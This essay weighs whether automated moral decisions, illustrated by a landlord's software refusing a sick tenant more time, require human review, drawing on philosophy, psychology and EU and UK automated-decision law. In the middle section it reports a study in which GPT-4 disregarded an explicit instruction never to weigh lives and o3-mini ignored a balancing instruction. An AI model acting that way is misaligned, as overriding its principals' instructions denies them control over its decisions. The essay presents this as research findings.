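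When a different reviewer takes each file, tenants whose cases are summarised are no longer at a disadvantage. The two tenants are still almost as likely as before to get different answers, because the outcome now depends on who reviews the case instead of how it was described. This is still an improvement, because the burden no longer falls on the same group each time. Giving both files to one reviewer reduces the inconsistency much more, and a standard that all reviewers actually followed would have a similar effect.

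Reconsidering refusals looks best in the table, but the improvement has little to do with human judgement. Granting more time to 60% of refused tenants at random would produce the same figures. Treatment becomes more equal because nearly every tenant gets more time, to the landlord's disadvantage.

The example also favours reviewers by assuming that the way a case is described does not affect them. A person who reads only the summary may well react to it as the model did. A more basic problem is that a reviewer with one file cannot see inconsistency, because the refusal looks arbitrary only when compared with the neighbour's file or a different description of the same case. Whether a duty of review would work depends just as much on whether reviewers catch the errors that a single file does reveal.

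Adding a person does not always improve the reading of a file. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked human readers and language models to predict it from the rest. Lawyers correctly predicted 59% of the hidden terms and language models 88%, and differently trained models repeatedly gave the same answer. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed to something unusual, but they still did better than every human group. The experiment is not evidence that models judge tenants well because, unlike a hidden contract term, a plea for more time has no right answer to check against. But it does count against any general assumption that human readers are better at working out what a document implies.

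### One model's quirk in every case

One advantage of human decisions over a single model's is that they vary from person to person. If 200 landlords each have their own prejudices, a tenant refused by one may do better with the next. But she meets the same obstacle each time if all 200 use the same model and it discounts third-person accounts. The prejudice is also harder to notice from the outcomes, because there are no dissenting decisions to compare them with.

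This is a good reason to worry about relying on one model, but a weaker reason to review each case. Human leanings are not always independent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that asylum grant rates varied with the judge's gender and earlier career, and leanings that many judges share do not cancel out. A lenient judge in the same court is also little comfort to an applicant before the harshest judge in Miami. And as long as landlords buy models from several vendors, those models will disagree with each other too.

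A quirk in one model is also easier to find than quirks in many people. In Partridge and Eldridge's study, 50 judges took six weeks to sentence 30 defendants, whereas researchers can give a model thousands of stories and change one feature at a time. Once a vendor finds the quirk, a single correction can reach every tenant, but nobody can correct 200 landlords that way. The danger of a shared quirk is therefore most directly a reason to test the system. Case-by-case review would help mainly if the reviewers were independent enough to disagree with the model, and they would then bring back some of the variation between people.

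### Consistent and wrong

Even perfect consistency would not make the decisions right. In Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise*, a review of the book, the reviewer sets out its division of total error into bias and noise. In symbols,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that the right extension for tenants like these is eight weeks. One model averages eight weeks with a standard deviation of three, so its mean squared error is 9. Another always gives two weeks. It has no noise at all, but its bias is six weeks and its mean squared error is 36. A test of consistency would favour the second model.

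The formula requires a right answer, and for many moral decisions nobody can supply one. Consistency therefore appeals to researchers, because they can measure it without settling what is right. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 28 tested whether a model's judgements were consistent, and only 10 tested whether a reasonable person could accept them.

Another way to find errors without a moral answer key is to check whether the model follows the principle it was told to apply. In the Bonn discussion paper *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) did this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, using 41 dilemmas. Most were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing fewer. They repeated each dilemma between 25 and 100 times per setting and collected 65,575 responses. The models received either no guidance or one of three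 instructions: to save as many lives as possible, never to weigh lives against each other, or to balance the two concerns. The ban on weighing lives reflects German constitutional law. The country's constitutional court relied on human dignity when it struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft.

Without guidance, the models chose the sacrifice 64% of the time, compared with 52% for people. They also differed from people about which sacrifices were acceptable. For sacrifices that people were 10 percentage points more willing to make, the models were only about 3 points more willing. This comparison is the weaker half of the study because some of the human answers came from a public web game of absurd trolley problems, whose players may not have been representative or serious. Engel and colleagues also accept that a popular answer is not necessarily lawful.

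The results on instructions are more troubling. When told never to weigh lives, GPT-4 still chose the sacrifice in 70% of its responses, down from 79% without guidance. In the classic version, where pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five people towards one, it pulled the lever under every instruction. Because that answer never changed, GPT-4 would have scored perfectly on a flip test while breaking the rule. Under the same ban, o3-mini's rate fell much further, from 76% to 13%. Engel and colleagues also fault o3-mini for ignoring the instruction to balance, since it still chose the sacrifice 73% of the time. That criticism is less convincing, because someone who balances the two concerns may often decide to save the larger number.

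All three models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but the finding that the fault changed between versions is less dated. GPT-3.5 often refused to decide, GPT-4 decided but overrode the ban, and o3-mini obeyed the ban but hardly reacted to the subtler instruction. Engel and colleagues found nothing in the public documentation that would have warned a legal user of these faults. They conclude that lawmakers should not let a model influence morally laden cases until tests show that its decisions broadly match the values of democratic institutions, and that every new version needs testing again.

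Suppose the landlord had told the software to ignore broken promises more than a year old, and the tenant had broken hers two years ago. If the model counts it anyway, and makes the same mistake for her neighbour, comparing the two decisions won't reveal the error. But a reviewer who has the instruction and the model's stated reason can find it in a single file. Case-by-case review is therefore better suited to catching consistent errors than the inconsistency that was supposed to justify it.

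### What the argument supports

Inconsistency does not justify a general duty to have a person approve every moral decision. If different people approve different files, treatment could remain almost as unequal as before. The duty would also be hard to confine to AI, because if unequal treatment of like cases is enough to require review, the human decisions in the asylum and sentencing studies require it too. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues drew roughly that conclusion, and recommended better training and more effective, independent appeals for asylum applicants.

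The argument supports requiring someone to look for arbitrary differences across many cases, and to look again when the model changes. It also supports individual review when the case is close, the consequences are serious, and the reviewer can see the person's own words, apply a standard shared with other reviewers, and compare similar files. A tenant who can show that the verdict changes when her story is retold without altering its substance has a strong claim to a fresh decision under those conditions. Whether a person must make that decision depends on whether a cheaper remedy, such as running several retellings through the model, would protect her equally well.

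Even this narrower case for review depends on how the model performs. If a vendor made the model give the same answer however people told the same story, the tenant could no longer complain that her neighbour had fared better. She might still object that the model had refused them both for a bad reason, or that no person had considered her request.

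## Are there reasons for human review that more reliable AI would not remove?

Suppose the vendor fixes every fault that the tests exposed. The new model gives the same answer however the tenant's story is presented, follows its instructions, and returns verdicts that thoughtful people accept as reasonable. If it still refuses her request, she can no longer complain of error or bad luck, but she may feel wronged because no person considered it. Philosophers and lawyers have defended that complaint in several ways, each of which would require something slightly different from the landlord.

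### Moral understanding

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. With further treatment, the father will probably live another decade in poorer health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it recommends, and sleeps well. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, although people don't mind when someone uses an app to calculate a mortgage or takes a mechanic's word about a car.

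Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that a sum is the same problem for everyone, while a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. If things go badly, Adam will feel remorse for his own decision, and it will not comfort him that the app's advice was good. Moral advice also has authority partly because of the life of the person who gives it. A machine has no life that could show it understands what is at stake, so in Sparrow's view it can be neither wise nor foolish.

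In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022), the ethicist Nikolaj Møller replies that good judgement matters more than this kind of authority. Readers often recognise wisdom in a book without seeing the author's face. Møller also describes Henry, a shy man with a stutter who advises only his family but judges moral questions in his Christian community extremely well. Anyone who knew this would have reason to follow his advice, even though he does not speak with authority.

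This reply is persuasive about advice, since the landlord would have good reason to listen to a model that judged better. But Møller agrees with Sparrow that whoever acts on the advice remains responsible, which matters more for human review. Sparrow concludes that the designers and users of a system are the ones doing the ethics, and that this may be a strong reason not to use AI when the stakes are high enough. Sparrow does not conclude that a person must make every morally loaded decision as it arises.

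The argument is also less general than Adam's story makes it look, because Adam is deciding about his own father. We expect an official who decides a stranger's claim to keep their own life story out of the decision. Most people would call the wide variation in criminal sentences from judge to judge a defect.

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules for a machine to apply. Judgement takes abilities such as imagining moral situations and adjusting general principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. This objection was stronger when programmers wrote a system's rules by hand. Language models learn from examples, and Kilov and colleagues found that recent ones list the morally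 relevant features of a case fairly consistently. Purves and colleagues hold that machines cannot have the necessary abilities even in principle. But if the model's answers are good, the tenant still needs a reason to care that it lacks those abilities.

They try to explain why with their other objection, that an autonomous weapon cannot act for moral reasons at all, however good its targeting. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who fights in a just war and kills only legitimate targets, but is unmoved by the reasons that make the killing permissible. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, even if his conduct was faultless. Purves and colleagues think other considerations could outweigh this objection, for example if the weapons made far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers do.

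Arguably, we owe people a good decision, whatever produced it. If a landlord gives a tenant another month only to avoid a bad online review, the tenant has little to complain about. Motives matter more when the landlord refuses, because a refusal out of contempt insults her in a way that the same refusal on fair grounds would not. But a model feels no contempt. At worst, its refusal lacks a good motive, and that alone doesn't seem to wrong her if the stated reasons are sound. The lack of a good motive is a stronger objection in criminal punishment, which is partly an expression of blame. A machine that cannot blame anyone may be unable to punish in the full sense, even if it chooses the sentence well.

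### Dignity and being heard

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that people rightly care about procedures as well as outcomes. With a cancer diagnosis, accuracy may matter so much that patients hardly mind whether the diagnosis comes from a doctor or a program. But a robot judge, even one less biased and more consistent than a human judge, would sacrifice the reciprocity among fellow citizens that Tasioulas considers central to the rule of law. A human judge lives under the same law as the defendant and could one day be tried under it. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* reports Tasioulas's further point that better outcomes would not establish that an AI system could justify its decisions and answer for them.

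Tasioulas also doubts that every such question has a single best answer. A bail decision may depend on the risk that the defendant will abscond, the gravity of the charge and the needs of the defendant's children. If several answers are reasonable, some of what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call noise is acceptable variation, and choosing among the answers is a valuable exercise of human autonomy. But that autonomy belongs to the decision-maker, and the tenant may care more about predictability than about her landlord's freedom to choose. Tasioulas concedes that balancing autonomy against consistency is difficult, especially in public decisions.

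Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part, the demand for reasoned and individual decisions, and the wider effects on society. Huq finds none of them sufficient. On dignity, Huq points out that a human hearing can be humiliating. A claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in a few minutes and may dislike her, and an impersonal program could spare her that. Human decisions are not always easier to understand than a program's, since nobody can inspect another person's mind and officials often give no reasons.

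Huq takes the case of Catherine Taylor more seriously. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and no one discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that we should judge a system by all its results. Reviewers would also overturn some correct refusals, and the people most likely to appeal are the better-off and better-informed, who are not necessarily those the system has wronged. Repairing the system would help everyone, including people who never complain. Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, made by a tool that is trained on sound data and meets the standards of its industry.

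In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq gives the example of a badly calibrated tool, Michigan's MiDAS system, which tagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015. About 85% of the tags were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% of their fraud findings were false. Unless their cases were easier, human involvement reduced the error rate considerably but still left it high. Huq would enforce the proposed right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because lawsuits by individuals give a partial picture of what has gone wrong.

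Tasioulas and Huq disagree less than they seem to, because Huq thinks machines should not make morally charged judgements at all. Huq's reason is technical. Machine learning is good at empirical prediction, but in 2020 there was little sign that it could handle ethical questions. Language models now give reasoned answers to such questions, and if those answers became reliable enough, this reason for excluding machines would no longer apply. Huq's alternative would be hard to apply to the tenant, though, because an auditor can check a fraud finding against the facts but not a judgement about what she deserves.

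She might also complain that the model treated her as a type of tenant and not as herself. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. This objection applies less to a model that reads her messages than to a credit score. Individual treatment also may not require a person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes assessing data-driven rules by three factors: individualisation, uncertainty and harm. A program could consider all three, for instance by not refusing extra time whenever its judgement was uncertain and an eviction filing would cause serious harm.

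### Duties that come with a relationship

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that doctors, judges and citizens have duties that they should be very reluctant to hand to a machine, even one that always reaches the conclusion an expert would. The argument relies on "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply as moral agents. On this view, someone refused cover for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for her life and accepts the weight of making it. A doctor who merely reports a program's output has not done this. Susienka doubts that letting staff override the program would solve the problem, because they would be under pressure to conform and would rarely use that power.

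Unlike Sparrow's argument, this one explains directly what the affected person loses. But it sets a standard that many human decisions fail to meet. A judge with a crowded list may barely look up at the defendant, and a landlord with ten minutes to read sixty files recognises none of the people in them. The argument therefore supports requiring attention, which only a person can give, and human review does not guarantee it.

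Respect can also conflict with the quality of the decision. Suppose software allocated scarce hospital beds with clearly better results than doctors. A patient who died because of a doctor's worse choice would have gained little from the doctor's willingness to bear the weight of it. Susienka accepts that such trade-offs may sometimes favour AI, and would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, for example because they have faced biased courts. A compromise may also be possible. Susienka asks that someone endorse the judgement for the particular patient. A doctor who studies a program's recommendation, comes to agree with it and explains it to the patient seems able to do that, even though the program produced it.

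The landlord is a weaker case. A doctor is supposed to act for the patient's benefit, but the landlord and the tenant have opposed interests in the rent. The landlord may owe her little beyond the lease and ordinary decency. Her six years in the flat might add to that obligation if they know each other, but a landlord with several dozen flats may never have met her. The argument would apply more strongly to a council housing officer whose job includes looking after tenants.

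### Who settles contested values?

Citizens disagree about whether illness should excuse a broken promise. If one company's model is used to settle that question for thousands of tenants, the company has in effect made a rule that nobody voted for. Tasioulas objects that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites choose the values in AI systems, with little democratic control. Citizens' participation in collective decisions can improve them, but Tasioulas also values it because it affirms people's status as free and equal.

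Susienka similarly argues that fewer people confront a law's effects when software applies it. An official who has to impose a penalty on a particular person may come to doubt the law behind it, and a jury can refuse to convict. People may also lose the skill of judging. *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's response to the Pope's 2026 encyclical on AI, warns that practical judgement withers when people defer too much to AI.

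These are good reasons for public control over the standards, but they do not show that a person must decide each case. A private landlord has no more democratic mandate than a software company, and neither does a reviewer whom the landlord hires. Suppose an elected council published its criteria for giving tenants more time, tested a model against them, and could change them after a vote. The council would have a better claim to democratic authority than forty housing officers who each applied their own criteria. Huq similarly argues that human discretion can keep legal standards open to revision, but that a political system can provide this flexibility in other ways. Voters might even knowingly choose automation, and a democrat could hardly object as long as voters could reverse the choice.

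People who deal with hard cases notice where a rule goes wrong, and the council would still lose that knowledge if its officers stopped deciding cases. It could preserve some of it by having officers decide a random sample of cases themselves.

### Do people object to machines making moral decisions?

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. Participants objected to machines making these decisions, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel, and they objected even when the decisions turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice was one of the more promising ways to reduce this aversion, but Bigman and Gray found it difficult to eliminate.

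Later research suggests that people may mind a machine's decision most when it overrides someone. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a dilemma from Laakasuo and colleagues in which a doctor orders a nurse, either human or robot, to medicate an unwilling patient. In studies published in 2023, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people preferred both nurses to respect the patient's wishes, but were less accepting of forced medication when the nurse was a robot.

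People can be much more receptive to moral advice from AI than to moral decisions made by it. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above that of the New York Times's ethics columnist. Some people would even give AI political power. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, though this may reflect their opinion of politicians more than their trust in machines.

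Even a strong and stable aversion to machine decisions would not settle what is right. Sparrow, a critic of moral machines, cites the history of slavery to show that most people can be wrong about ethics. People may also dislike machine decisions because they overestimate human ones, or because they forgive a machine's mistakes less readily. Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower success rate. Huq also suggests that what feels dehumanising today may seem ordinary to our children.

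The aversion still has some moral weight. Distress is a harm, and people may accept a result more readily if they feel that an official has heard them, although researchers dispute that effect. These are reasons to offer a human decision to anyone who wants one, but weaker reasons to impose it on someone who doesn't, such as a tenant who would rather not discuss her illness with her landlord.

### When must a person decide, and when is it enough to answer or listen?

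The arguments about right reasons, reciprocity and special relationships imply that a person should decide. They are most convincing when the decision condemns someone, as a criminal sentence does, or when the decision-maker is supposed to care for the person affected, as a doctor is. The decision-maker may use a program's recommendation but has to reach their own view. Signing the recommendation unread would satisfy none of these arguments, so a duty of review that produced only signatures would add work without showing anyone more respect.

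Sparrow's point about responsibility requires only that a person answer for the decision. The landlord may use the model but cannot tell the tenant that the software decided. The landlord has to know the reasons for the refusal and be willing to defend them to her as the landlord's own. A public body would also have to defend its criteria to voters, which would largely meet the democratic argument. Whether anyone can fairly be blamed for a machine's unforeseen decision is a separate problem.

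An appeal can satisfy the tenant's wish to be heard if it happens before the landlord files. If only the facts mattered, a program could accept the hospital letter and run the case again. But if she wants acknowledgement from someone who can understand how the illness affected her, the listener has to be human, and better software is unlikely to change that. Huq's worry about who appeals applies here too, because a tenant who was too ill or too ashamed to ask would get no hearing. The landlord would have to offer her one before the software starts proceedings.

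## What does automated decision law require?

European Union law may already require the landlord to involve a person before nine o'clock. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. The United Kingdom kept this rule after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 replaced it with one that lets software make most of these decisions as long as people can challenge them. How both laws apply depends on how seriously a decision affects someone and whether a person played a real part in it.

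### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. A program that refuses a visa changes the applicant's legal position. A program that rejects an online credit application doesn't, but it may affect the applicant about as seriously. A program that recommends films also makes choices about people, but these rarely affect them enough for Article 22 to apply.

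The GDPR does not define "solely". If any human contact with the file were enough, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to press a button. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection regulators therefore called for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The test of meaningful human involvement comes from their reading of "solely".

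There are three exceptions under which a company may leave a decision to software: if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. The regulators read "necessary" narrowly, so a company cannot rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work. A shop that receives thousands of online credit applications an hour might persuade them that no staff could answer in time, but a landlord with several dozen flats probably could not.

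A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on legislation, that legislation must contain suitable safeguards.

A human can be involved before or after a decision takes effect. If someone is meaningfully involved before, Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise, the company must qualify for an exception, and the person affected can usually ask for a review afterwards.

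Article 22 has a stricter rule for sensitive information, including health data. Even when an exception applies, software may not base the decision on such data unless the person explicitly consents to that use or the law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The tenant's message about her hospital stay is health data, so her case could depend on this rule.

### When a score counts as the decision

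One company often calculates a score and another acts on it. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice had to determine which of the two makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency for an explanation and asked it to erase data they believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

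The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another body "draws strongly" on it when setting up, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not have got an explanation of the score from either company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score.

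The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, even though it is worded as a right. A company can therefore violate it even if no one objects, so the article also protects people who never find out that a program made a decision about them.

The judgment makes it harder to satisfy the law just by placing a person at the end of the process. SCHUFA's score is still more than advice if a bank employee signs every refusal. But the Court did not specify when a decision draws strongly on a score, and frequent agreement with the score is weak evidence of deference, as in the Durham police example. How staff respond when the file contains good evidence against the score would be more informative.

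Tenant screening companies that score applicants for many landlords are in much the same position as SCHUFA. The manager who told Louis that nobody could override the SafeRent result relied entirely on the score. In the EU, the screening company itself would probably have had to justify that score under Article 22. If a vendor only runs software on a landlord's instructions, the landlord remains the "controller" under the GDPR and has to comply with Article 22. The SCHUFA ruling therefore matters little for the tenant in arrears, whose landlord both instructs the software and lets it act.

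### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts. The case concerned accusations of dishonesty. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring Facebook users' data to the United States.

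The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, took them to the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, though Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, gives 2020 as the starting year.

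The AP found that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and blocked them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions had a significant effect because blocked drivers could not accept rides through Uber and lost the income. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to the EDPB, Uber has since stopped the violations.

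A finding of fraud is a moral judgement as well as a factual one. *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Uber's systems concluded that some drivers had taken unnecessary detours to inflate their fares, and flagged others for accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Location data can show that a driver took a longer route, but not why. The driver may have avoided a closed road, followed the passenger's directions or misread the map. To call the detour fraud, the system has to conclude that the driver meant to cheat someone, which is a judgement of blame. Uber also had to choose how much suspicion was enough, which involves the same trade-off as setting the benefits office's fraud threshold.

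Blocking a driver for low ratings is less clearly a moral decision, because passengers have already judged the driver and the software may only compare an average with a minimum. But the ratings may reflect heavy traffic or a passenger's prejudice, and someone has to decide whether it is fair to end a driver's work because of them. The AP did not need to settle which of these decisions were moral, because software alone made them and drivers lost income.

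Uber told reporters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and considered the fine disproportionate. According to Stanciuc, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. In Gore-Langton's report, Uber instead says that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, and that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. "No longer" suggests that Uber once did so, but it may only be the reporter's paraphrase. Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the EDPB noted that no court had yet given a final judgment.

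The dispute over permanent deactivations is about facts, and Uber's records of who reviewed which account should help settle it. The defence that suspensions were brief is harder to assess, because Article 22 sets no minimum period. Losing two days' fares could put a driver who rents a car by the week in trouble, while another driver might barely notice an hour offline. Uber has a fair reason to act quickly, since a dishonest driver could go on overcharging passengers while a person studied the file. That is a good argument for a short automatic hold followed quickly by a human decision, but a weaker one for leaving the driver blocked until they complain.

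The case also shows how slowly a regulator can act. The CNIL received the complaint in 2020, and the decision is dated August 2026. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring their data to the United States. Large fines may well deter other companies, but these came years too late to help a driver who needed the account back that week.

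### The UK's more permissive rules

In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 for decisions made since 5 February 2026. They move the law from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive approach, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains. (The DUAA is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change.)

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect. For decisions that meet both definitions, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement,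 so they could relax or tighten the test later.

The main difference from EU law is that an organisation no longer needs a contract, a statute or consent to let software decide. Article 22B still prohibits an organisation from leaving a significant decision to software in two situations. The first is when it relies on "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis for certain pre-approved public purposes. The second is when the decision is based even partly on sensitive data, unless the person has explicitly consented, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

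The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted guidance on what counts as meaningful. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
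- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects the person to apply these criteria to every decision, and says that occasional spot checks are not enough. If a manager checks one file in ten, nobody reviews the other nine decisions.

Human involvement also has to come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO treats the decision as solely automated, although the later review may satisfy the duty to provide human intervention.

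The ICO finds meaningful involvement where a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. That is a little generous, because a manager who looks only at the clocking-in times will confirm that the employee was late without learning, for example, that she was caring for a sick parent. Whether she deserves a warning depends on facts the system never collected. The criteria for meaningful involvement require the reviewer to consider what the decision was based on, but they do not clearly require anyone to look for missing facts.

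The ICO also takes a fairly narrow view of what a "decision" is, while the EDPS takes a broader one. For the ICO, software that only applies a rule set by a person, such as a list of accepted payment cards, is not making a decision of its own. A company like Uber might argue that a minimum driver rating is such a rule. The argument would probably fail, because an average rating, unlike the brand of a payment card, evaluates a person.

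The guidance still appears to be a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and the law firm Hogan Lovells reported that the final version was due that summer. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presents the March text as a draft, and the previous guidance remains available until a final version replaces it. The five criteria could therefore change, but the statutory test of meaningful involvement is already in force.

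### How common are these decisions?

In 2024, 1% of British businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making, in which software decides alone, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects. Among large firms the figure was 10%. Public bodies also use automated decision-making, for example to check eligibility for welfare and detect fraud.

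The 1% is probably too low, because businesses reported their own practices. The ICO points out that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support". Some are surely right, but a firm that relies on spot checks might say the same in good faith and be wrong under the draft guidance. The assessment also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% said they did so significantly. Those answers do not show whether anyone checked each decision before it took effect.

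Other surveys can make automation look much more common. Among UK financial firms in 2024, 55% of AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Most of the 55% must therefore have involved people at some stage, so they may not meet the legal definition.

According to the assessment, 91% of UK adults have concerns that computers will increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. This is good evidence that people want safeguards, but it does not show that 91% would support the EU's prohibition over the UK's right to challenge. Someone could have concerns and still prefer a quick automated answer to a slow human one.

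### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The EU may also relax its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have reworded Article 22 to say that companies "may" make significant decisions by software alone, but only under the three existing exceptions. It would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

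The change to the contract exception probably mattered more than the new wording, even though the wording sounds like a reversal. A decision that fitted none of the exceptions would have been unlawful under either wording. But the contract exception is hard to use if it fails whenever a person could make the decision, because with enough staff people could make almost any decision. Businesses can fairly complain that the exception would then cover almost nothing. If the possibility of using people is ignored, however, a company could call automation necessary when it is only cheaper.

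Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, initially dropped the change. The first full draft of their position, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22.

According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, a second draft brought back an amendment to Article 22 at the request of several governments. The draft kept the right not to be subject to an automated decision and left its three exceptions unchanged. It moved the more permissive reading of "necessary" to a recital, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret a law. Under that reading, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if software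 is not the only way to make it. The Council's next draft, in May, also kept the rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision.

This change is weaker than the Commission's, because a recital cannot override the article it explains. But regulators have relied on their own reading of "necessary" to keep the contract exception narrow, and a recital that contradicts that reading would be hard for them to ignore.

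The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* summarises the agreement without mentioning Article 22 and explains that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. Parliament still had none on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). For now, the 2018 version of Article 22 remains in force.

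### The tenant under both laws

A regulator in either place would probably find the effect on the tenant significant enough, because the software decides whether to start eviction proceedings, and the filing alone can harm her. The ICO lists access to housing among the effects that organisations should consider, and treats a lettings platform that judges whether someone may rent a property as making a decision about them. The landlord might argue that refusing the tenant more time is not a significant decision, since she had no right to an extension and a judge will decide whether she loses her home. This is a reasonable argument about the eviction itself, but it does not address the harm from filing.

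Under EU law, the landlord would then need an exception. The lease is a contract, but the landlord can perform it without having software decide which tenants deserve extra time, and no law is likely to authorise the practice. A line in the lease accepting automated decisions would hardly count as explicit consent, and a tenant who needs a home may not be free to refuse it. The landlord would have a better argument if the Council's recital became law, because it would no longer matter that a person could easily read the file. But the landlord would still have to explain why deciding on extra time is necessary for the lease.

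In the UK, the landlord would not normally need an exception. If the tenant had blamed her arrears on reduced working hours and never mentioned the hospital, the software could lawfully refuse her and file the claim, as long as the landlord supplied the four safeguards. She could then send her evidence and ask for a person to reconsider. But the review might come after the filing, and withdrawing the claim might not erase the record of it.

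But her message mentions the hospital, so Article 22B probably prevents the software from deciding alone. She has not explicitly consented, and a private landlord would struggle to show a substantial public interest. The table shows how the laws would probably apply to four arrangements if her message is in the file.

| What happens before nine o'clock | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
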